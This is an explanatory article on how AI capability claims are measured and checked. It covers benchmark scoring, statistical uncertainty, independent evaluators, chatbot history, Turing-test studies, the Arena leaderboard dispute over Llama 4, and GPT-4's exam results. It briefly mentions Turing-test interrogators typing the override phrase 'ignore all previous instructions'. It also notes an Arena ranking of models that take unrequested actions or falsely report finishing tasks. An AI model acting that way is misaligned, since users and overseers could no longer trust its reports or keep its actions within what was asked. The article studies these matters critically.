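# How reliable are claimed AI milestones? From chatbots to reasoning models

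## How a claim about an AI model's ability is made and checked

A milestone claim is a public statement that an AI system has reached a named level, such as passing an exam, winning an olympiad medal or solving an open problem in mathematics. AI developers have made many such claims since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Many rely on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Outside checks weakened some claims and supported others, and later models made some of the doubts outdated. To follow these disputes, readers need a rough idea of how the systems work and how a figure like "85%" is produced.

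### What a language model does

Most of these claims are about large language models. A large language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The network computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers.

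Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer has the network predict each next token in a huge collection of text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) gives the word "bank" as an example of what the network has to learn. Neighbouring words such as "river" help show which meaning is intended.

A pretrained model can continue text but does not yet answer questions well, so developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower goal. They first train it on example answers that people wrote. Then people rank several of the model's own answers, a separate network learns to predict those rankings, and the developer adjusts the language model towards answers that rank higher. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pretraining. In the early OpenAI work that Türkoğlu describes, it took about 65 units of computation,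 compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Yet people preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Many recent claims are about reasoning models and agents. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to act in repeated steps.

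### The choices behind "85%, better than experts"

Suppose a developer announces that model X scores 85% on a science test and beats experts. To produce that score, a program puts each question into a prompt, sends it to the model, extracts the chosen letter from the reply and compares it with an answer key. GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, is scored this way. Even this simple procedure varies. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, compared four common programs for giving the test and found that no two used the same prompt.

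The name "Model X" may refer to more than one setup. A developer can offer one model at several levels of reasoning effort, which differ in how much computation the model uses to answer a question (test-time compute). The hosting company also affects the scores of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same models through different hosts, and the scores differed for every model it tried. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors. At one host, the reasoning-effort setting did not reach the model, so all three levels performed alike.

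A score also depends on the harness, the software that prompts a model, gives it tools, retries and checks its work. The harness matters little on a multiple-choice test. But Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks from real software projects, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 (both are 2025 models). Evaluators who want to compare models give them all the same plain harness, while those who want to know the most a model can do use the best one available, so they publish different scores for the same benchmark.

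The developer also decides how many attempts go into each scored answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, scored 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition with one answer per problem. Türkoğlu notes that the score rose to 86.7% when the developers sampled many answers to each problem and took the most common one.

A reported score may not cover every question in a test. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its models o3 and o4-mini because it had trouble setting up the rest. A more serious concern is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or answers, or close copies of them. The model's score can then reflect memory rather than skill. Evaluators guard against this by using questions that appeared after the model's training data ended, or a held-out set, which they keep from the developer so that nobody can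 train on it.

Grading is easy with an answer key and harder for essays or multi-step work, where evaluators often use another language model as the grader. Türkoğlu cites a test in which GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of clear-cut comparisons between two answers. Agreement fell towards 70% when the competing models were close in quality, which is when accurate judging matters most for a ranking. Automatic checks can also mislead if the rule they apply does not match the ability being tested. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes this point about five widely used agent benchmark set-ups, for which it found no assessment of the grading that would let a reader interpret a score of 82% as 82% of the intended ability.

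A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same test as the AI. A claim that a model "beats experts" means little unless the developer says who the experts were, how many took part, and how much time and help they had. GPT-4's reported percentile on the bar exam, for instance, depended on which test-takers it was ranked against. Reports often omit such details. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports for models that handle images as well as text, and of the 49 that gave a human baseline, only one stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state the number of participants, how they recruited them and how the human test differed from the AI's. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people the same instructions and tools as the AI, and drawing them from a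 representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That would be a sensible baseline for claims of "human-level" ability, but it would not support a claim about experts.

### How much of a score is chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that could have been on it. Another draw would have produced another score. The standard error measures how widely such scores typically scatter, and for a test with right-or-wrong answers it is

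√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. For model X on a 198-question test, √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) comes to about 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives the usual 95% interval, here roughly 80% to 90%. If the experts averaged 81%, model X has not clearly beaten them, and their average has an error of its own, a large one if few people sat the test.

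Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. Repeating the same questions helps less. In Miller's example, with questions spread evenly from easy to hard, two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. More repeats could cut it by at most two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Related questions, such as several about the same passage, also add less information than independent ones. A reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages had a standard error three times as large as the simple formula gives.

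The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score alone. If each score has a standard error of 2.5 points, the difference has a standard error of about 3.5, and a lead of less than 7 points could be luck. Comparing the models question by question is more precise, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the threshold drops to about 5 points. Public rankings often don't account for this uncertainty. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed one comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

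Agents' scores also vary between runs because a small early difference can send a long task down another path. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their agent set-ups ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even when they turned off the deliberate randomness in the choice of tokens. They used open-weight models of middling strength, so the range may differ for the strongest systems. Still, a gain of two or three points from a single run is weak evidence of a real improvement.

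Retries can change a score much more. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k tries. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, the share that it solves in all k tries. If a model gets a task right 80% of the time and each try is independent, the chance that it fails eight times in a row is 0.2 to the power of 8, less than 3 in a million, so it will almost always succeed at least once. The chance that it succeeds all eight times is 0.8 to the power of 8, about 17%. A developer could truthfully report almost 100%, 80% or 17% for the same model on the same task.

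In practice nobody knows the true 80%. Evaluators see c successes in n tries, and the standard estimate of pass@k, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is the share of all possible groups of k tries that contain a success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. If a model succeeds in 5 of 10 tries, 10 of the 45 possible pairs of tries contain no success, so pass@2 is about 78%. Squaring the observed failure rate and subtracting the result from one gives 75%. This shortcut generally gives too low an estimate.

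*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of AI models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 tries at each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single tries but solved only 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 tries. For Kimi-K3, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. If all the tasks had been equally hard for Claude Opus 5, its chance of solving a given task 20 times in a row would have been about 0.03% (0.665 to the power of 20). So it must handle nearly half of the tasks dependably and fail sometimes or always on the rest, which the 66.5% average doesn't show.

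The fair measure depends on the job. For an open mathematical problem, one success in a thousand tries is enough if someone can recognise it. A company that lets an agent issue refunds needs a measure close to pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

### Can it be repeated, is it the right test, does it carry over?

People who argue about a milestone claim are often disputing different things. One may object that nobody else can reproduce the score, another that the test does not measure the ability it is named after, and a third that the model does not show the ability in real use.

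The evidence that published scores can be reproduced is fairly reassuring, at least for simple tests. Epoch AI compared published GPQA-Diamond scores for eight leading models, released between 2023 and 2025, with its own runs. None of the eight differed significantly. For GPT-5, OpenAI had reported 85.7% and Epoch AI got 84.5%. But the standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so the check could only have caught exaggerations of about 4 to 6 points or more. Epoch AI now regards top models as having saturated the test, which has lost most of its use for comparing them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes marking each score by whether the developer, a third party or both reported it, so that readers can see which scores have had any outside check.

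A score can be reproducible and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from research conferences. About a fifth of the papers did not define the ability they set out to measure, and nearly half of the definitions given were contested. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. One example in the review is a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

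Doing well on a test is also different from being useful in practice. Model X might know graduate-level science as well as its score suggests but be no help in a laboratory, where problems don't come with four answers to choose from. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding should apply only to the version and the use that the evaluators examined. The same model may draft emails and screen job applicants, and a good result in one role is little evidence of how well it performs in the other.

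### Who checks, who pays and who lets them in

An independent evaluation is a test that someone other than the system's developer runs or grades. The definition in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) also requires evaluators to be free to interpret and publish their findings, able to repeat the tests, and secure enough to continue their work.

As of 2026, fairly few organisations do this work on the most advanced models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the private evaluators, which often focus on particular risks. It also names government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from elsewhere. University teams also contribute, including the Stanford group behind HELM, which *The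 AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists as an evaluation provider alongside independent laboratories and auditors.

Public money pays for the government institutes, and grants support much of the academic and nonprofit work. Developers also commission and pay for evaluations of their own models. Kalkar and colleagues, who themselves work for evaluation organisations, regard this as a conflict of interest. Evaluators can also come to depend on a company that gives them free use of its models or computers, since it can withdraw that access. Even Epoch AI, which has a good record, has such ties. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosting companies, donated the credits for Epoch AI's study of hosts, and OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI built.

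How much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim. Anyone who can pay for a released model can rerun a public test on it, but testing an unreleased model or finding out what was in its training data requires the developer's consent. Tech Policy Press notes that CAISI works through voluntary agreements. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the developer Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British institute. The White House's framework for evaluating advanced models is also voluntary, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only the participating companies would see the details. Access also varies among evaluators. Adan and colleagues reviewed three joint exercises by an international network of government institutes and found that the institutes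 in charge also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote tasks and translated test data, but there is no record of it running a model.

Outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch problems that arise during development. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the companies, and in October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. In the first resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found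 most informative, so readers must take more on trust than they would with a public benchmark.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

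Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law of September 2026 that lets organisations become officially recognised verifiers but doesn't require developers to hire them. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have yearly outside audits for catastrophic risks. Neither law would require the developer of model X to show anyone how it arrived at 85%.

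## Chatbots from ELIZA to ChatGPT and the verdicts of human judges

Before chatbots had benchmarks, people judged them by talking to them. Many still do, and one of the most cited AI rankings of 2026 is based on votes by visitors to a website. Human judges can assess open-ended conversation, for which nobody can write an answer key. But a likeable manner can sway them, and they rarely check facts.

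### Programs that matched patterns

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s and described it in a 1966 paper. Most histories count it as the first chatbot. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he meant it as a platform for research into human-machine conversation, and it became famous as a chatbot by accident.

ELIZA followed scripted rules and learned nothing from data. It scanned the user's sentence for keywords and applied a rewriting rule for the highest-ranked one. In one of Weizenbaum's examples, a rule split "It seems that you hate me" around "you" and "me" and put the word between them into a template, which gave "What makes you think I hate you?" When no keyword matched, the program printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on." Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist, a role in which repeating someone's words can pass for listening. Some users confided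 in it, and people now call the tendency to see understanding in such output the ELIZA effect. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes finding an original printout in Weizenbaum's archives and running the program again on an emulated 1960s computer.

For decades, chatbot builders mostly wrote more rules. The Loebner Prize, a regular contest that began in 1991, rewarded the program that judges found most humanlike. The first winner, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, competed on the topic of "whimsical conversation", so nonsensical replies did not seem out of place. Richard Wallace's A.L.I.C.E., which won three times between 2000 and 2004, matched the user's words against tens of thousands of handwritten patterns. These programs could be entertaining, but their programmers had to foresee what people would type.

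### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, needed no such rules. Because it continued whatever text it received, users could set it a task by writing a few examples. For instance, the most likely continuation of "sea: mer, bread: pain, house:" is "maison". This method, called few-shot prompting, doesn't change the model's parameters.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reported that when people were asked to tell GPT-3's short news articles from human-written ones, they were right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The same model was unreliable at primary-school arithmetic. After seeing examples, it added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but it got only about 80% of three-digit sums and about a tenth of five-digit sums right.

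It was awkward to use, though. A user who typed a question might get a list of further questions, since text can plausibly continue that way too. Instruction tuning, further training on tasks phrased as instructions, reduced the problem. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei and colleagues at Google (2021) rephrased more than 60 existing datasets as instructions and trained a model on them. They tested it on types of task they had left out of this training. Without any examples in the prompt, it beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 test sets.

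OpenAI combined instructions with human ratings. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how the company made InstructGPT, ChatGPT's direct forerunner:

1. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on contractors' own answers to about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. From these rankings a second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a number, r. It treated the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), so equal numbers mean an even chance and a wide gap means near certainty.
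3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards answers with a high r. A penalty for moving too far from the model of the first stage discouraged strange texts that the reward model happened to overrate.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But InstructGPT's training rewards answers that raters like, so a rater who doesn't check a fact may reward a confident mistake.

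OpenAI released ChatGPT for free on November 30, 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. It used a newer model from the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI had trained in much the same way on conversations. ChatGPT could keep track of a discussion, draft letters and essays, imitate a style, summarise, translate, and write or correct short programs, a far wider range of tasks than any scripted chatbot could handle. Within months people were also reporting its scores on professional exams.

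When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". Within a week Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers from ChatGPT because too many looked right but were wrong. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented.

ChatGPT was still weak at arithmetic. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues (2023) found that it got only 55% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right. It had no calculator and produced the digits by predicting text. It also could not report the news, because it had no web access and its training data largely stopped in 2021.

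Tools such as web search and code execution later removed much of the trouble with arithmetic and current events, but confident nonsense has been harder to eliminate. In March 2026 Arena, the company that runs the public vote-based ranking, reported a test of more than 80 models on questions with nonsensical premises. The share of answers that clearly challenged the premise ranged from 2% to 91% across models.

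### Turing's test, Eugene Goostman and LaMDA

In 1950, before ELIZA, the mathematician Alan Turing made the best-known proposal for judging a machine by conversation. In his "imitation game", an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the person. Turing considered the test very general because the interrogator could ask about almost anything.

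Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Contest organisers later turned this prediction into a pass mark of fooling 30% of the judges.

On that basis, the University of Reading announced in June 2014 that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. At an event in London, 10 of 30 judges took it for a human after five-minute conversations. Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen had given the program the character of a 13-year-old boy from Odessa writing in a second language, which excused bad grammar, ignorance and changes of subject.

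Most AI researchers who commented rejected the claim. The program had failed to fool two-thirds of the judges, and Turing had offered the 30% figure as a prediction about the year 2000, without suggesting that reaching it would show intelligence. The program also did badly against a determined questioner. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, it replied, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?"

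In June 2022, the Washington Post reported a bolder claim by Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning capable of feelings. LaMDA was a language model that Google had trained for dialogue. Lemoine cited conversations in which it produced statements about its inner life and its fear of a shutdown. Google replied that its reviewers had found no evidence of sentience and much evidence against it. The company dismissed Lemoine in July, citing breaches of its data security rules.

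The transcript was weak evidence for anything beyond fluency. Lemoine had edited together several sessions, and he asked LaMDA whether it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient. A model that has learned to continue dialogues plausibly will tend to give answers that accept the premise of such a question. Janelle Shane, who writes about odd AI behaviour, showed this by interviewing GPT-3 about its life as a squirrel, which it described in detail. Whether a machine could be sentient remains an open question, but a model's statements about itself depend too much on the prompt to settle it.

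### The three-party test of 2025

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a much more careful version of Turing's game. Most earlier tests had been easier for the machine. GPT-4 had passed as human 54% of the time in a two-party test, where the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is human. In three-party tests of older language models, interrogators had identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

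The researchers recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website for paid study participants. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a human and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. The analysis covered 1,023 games.

The machines were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 and a version of ELIZA, included to check that the interrogators were paying attention. GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 each played with two prompts. Both told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied background such as recent news. One, the persona prompt, also told it to play an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture, uses some slang and mostly writes fewer than five words at a time. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

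| System | Students | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than humans in both groups. Its 73% comes from 254 games, so the 95% interval is roughly 67% to 78%, well above 50%. Llama 3.1 with the persona was not significantly different from humans among the students and did better than them among the Prolific workers. Without the persona, both models were clearly below 50% among the students, though not among the Prolific workers.

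Guessing may explain some of ELIZA's 23% win rate, but it can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%, because guessing can only pull a win rate towards 50%. If every wrong verdict about ELIZA had been a coin toss, interrogators would have been guessing in nearly half of its games. But many who chose ELIZA gave a reason, for example that an AI wouldn't be so rude. ELIZA's results are also a reason to be wary of the old 30% pass mark that Eugene Goostman became famous for beating. Among the Prolific workers, a version of a 1960s program came within three points of it.

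Jones and Bergen conclude that GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 pass the standard three-party test when given a suitable prompt, and that this is the first robust evidence of any system doing so. They don't think the need for a persona weakens the result, since a developer could train the same behaviour into a model. They also think superficial tricks can't explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person each time.

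That second argument is only partly convincing. Like Eugene Goostman's character, the persona excuses ignorance, and half the games had eight messages or fewer, which gave interrogators little evidence to judge by. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something strange or typed commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", which few of them tried.

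"Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" describes the test as a measure of humanlikeness, of which intelligence is only one part. The results support this reading, since GPT-4o scored no better than ELIZA, a far less capable system. The study did show that a language model could pass for a human stranger in a short online chat, which matters for fraud and manipulation whether or not the test measures intelligence. The paper suggests making the test harder with longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for correct verdicts.

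### How votes become a rating

Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023, relies on human judges. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Visitors submit new questions every day, so developers can't simply train a model on a fixed set of answers. The site later became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena.

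A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain that the site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports rankings. Each AI model gets a rating R, and on the scale familiar from chess the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

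OpenAI's reward model used the same formula, on a different scale, for raters' preferences. The site's software computes the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If voters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A's rating should be about 70 points higher. Two models can be ranked even if voters never compared them directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the site's weekly rankings, gives the ratings for November 16 to 22, 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 entered in seventh place with 1503. Under the formula, Gemini's 24-point lead means it would be expected to win 1 / (1 + 10^(−24/400)), or about 53%, of the votes against Claude. Against Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1488, it would be expected to win only about 56%.

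Small differences in rating can be due to chance. A rating based on 1,000 votes in evenly matched contests has a 95% interval of about 22 points either way, which is nearly the gap between first and seventh place. More votes shrink the interval, but the rating still measures the preferences of the people who use the site.

### Llama 4 and The Leaderboard Illusion

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models. Its announcement, which the blog thezvi quotes, gave a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reported that this put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the rated version was not the one people could download.

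The operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) found that its answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When the operators added the public version, it ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

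Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that Meta had labelled the version "Experimental" and that no rule specifically banned customised models. But the operators said, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and they promised to tighten their rules. The votes were real, but Meta was wrong to advertise one model with another's rating.

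The dispute widened three weeks later, when Singh and colleagues published an analysis of about 2 million contests involving 243 models. They found that some developers could test several unreleased versions on the site and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclosed this.

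To see how much luck could raise a rating, they secretly submitted the same model twice. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly says that the gap between the two identical models is ordinary noise, because their intervals overlap. But a developer could benefit from that noise by choosing the best of many results. With 27 identical models and about 1,000 votes each, the top scorer would be expected to land about 22 points above its true rating.

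LMArena also disputed the size of the advantage. In the study's simulations, the gain was about 100 points from 10 versions in one case and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen themselves, and the mismatch between the two figures supports this objection. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it fades as new votes come in.

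Eleven points is a reasonable estimate for luck alone, but it leaves out the advantage of trying many styles to see which one voters like. LMArena regards that as legitimate, on the grounds that it helps developers find their best model. It does so only if the voters' favourite is also better at other things, and the experimental Maverick suggests that this isn't always the case.

Data was also in dispute. Developers can learn from the requests that visitors send to their models, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the total. The operators said the study had undercounted open models, giving their share as 8.8% instead of 40.9%. This was largely a misunderstanding, because the study's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. It lists another 29.7% for open-weight models, which brings the total to 38.6%.

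In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on increasing amounts of the site's data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. This suggests that a model can get much better at the site's kind of request without improving much elsewhere. But as LMArena replied, a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't measure the gain in human votes.

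### The site in 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which gives the site's rules as of April 30, addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a rating before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will publish. If the two differ, the site removes the rating until it can test the public version. Ratings from private tests are preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release. The site also publishes a list of the models it has retired.

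But developers may still test several unreleased versions and withhold the other results. Singh and colleagues had proposed limiting developers to a fixed number of versions at a time, such as three, and publishing every score. The site adopted neither proposal, so its users still can't see how many versions a developer tested to get a rating.

The project has meanwhile become a large business. In June 2026, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that it had received more than 82 million votes and had annualised revenue of over $100 million. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

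The company has also begun to measure failures that a vote on style can miss. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) describes a new ranking of models by whether they take actions nobody asked for, attribute facts to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task.

Arena makes its money by selling detailed evaluations to businesses and AI developers. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena's rankings when they launch models, and that its only direct competitor, Yupp, shut down in March.

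## The exam results of ChatGPT and GPT-4

Professional exams offer a firmer standard than website votes on which of two answers people prefer, because exams have answer keys, pass marks and thousands of human candidates for comparison. Between December 2022 and June 2023, researchers and OpenAI reported results for the company's models on exams for doctors, lawyers and university students. Some of these claims held up much better than others.

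### ChatGPT and the medical licensing questions

Doctors in the United States must pass the three-part United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Step 1 covers basic science, Step 2CK covers clinical knowledge, and Step 3 is for doctors who have begun their training after medical school. *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023) reported that ChatGPT scored "at or near the passing threshold" on all three.

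The researchers tested ChatGPT on official sample questions rather than the real exam. They took 376 questions from June 2022, removed those with images, and typed the remaining 350 or so into the chatbot, starting a new conversation each time. They posed every question in three formats: without the answer options, as printed, and with a request to justify each choice. Two physicians independently graded the replies as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate, and a third settled 21 disputed cases.

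The pass mark varies by year but is about 60%. In each cell below, the first figure leaves out the indeterminate replies and the second counts them as failures.

| Question format | Step 1 | Step 2CK | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 55.8% / 36.1% | 59.1% / 56.9% | 61.3% / 55.7% |
| With justification | 64.5% / 41.2% | 52.4% / 49.5% | 65.2% / 59.8% |
| Without answer options | 75.0% / 45.4% | 61.5% / 54.1% | 68.8% / 61.5% |

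The second figure is fairer, because a human candidate gets no credit without choosing an answer. By that measure, ChatGPT reached 60% in only one of the nine cells. "Near passing" reasonably describes its results on Steps 2CK and 3, but it is generous for Step 1, where about a third of its replies to the printed questions were indeterminate.

*Analyzing Question Characteristics Influencing ChatGPT's Performance in 3000 USMLE®-Style Questions* reported a similar result from a larger test, in which ChatGPT correctly answered 57.7% of 3,000 practice questions for Step 2CK. ChatGPT probably did not get its original scores from memory, since the sample questions behind those scores came out after its training data largely ended. Kung and colleagues also searched Google for a random selection of those sample questions and found no earlier copies.

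They also found that when ChatGPT had to justify its choices and got the answer wrong, its explanation still agreed with the wrong answer 85% of the time. A coherent explanation was therefore a poor sign that the answer was right, which matters to anyone using a chatbot to study.

### GPT-4's table of exams

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size and the contents of its training data, but listed the model's results on 34 exams and contests. The selection below gives the approximate percentile in brackets, meaning the share of human test-takers who scored lower.

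| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (law licence) | 298 of 400 (90th) | 213 (10th) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 (88th) | 149 (40th) |
| GRE Verbal (graduate admission) | 169 of 170 (99th) | 154 (63rd) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (54th) | 4 (54th) |
| AP Biology (advanced school course) | 5 of 5 (85th–100th) | 4 (62nd–85th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
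| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) | 36 (10th–19th) |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | rating 392 (below 5th) | 260 (below 5th) |

The results were far more uneven than the headlines made them seem. On the AMC 10, GPT-4 got 5 of 25 questions right, as many as random guessing among the five options would give on average. The contest awards 6 points for a correct answer and 1.5 for a blank, so a blank paper would have scored higher, with 37.5 points.

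For most of the exams, OpenAI used published past papers or practice books. On multiple-choice sections, staff showed GPT-4 some worked examples from a similar exam. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation for each question before choosing an answer. Staff usually adjusted their method on one exam and ran a second exam once for the final score, which kept them from tuning the prompts to the questions in the second exam.

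GPT-4 had one attempt at each essay question. Where the quality of the writing mattered, one or two contractors with experience of marking such essays graded the answers. OpenAI then combined the section scores using the best public approximation of each exam's scoring rules and looked up the percentile in published score distributions. The bar exam was different, because outside researchers ran it and the examiners publish no percentiles.

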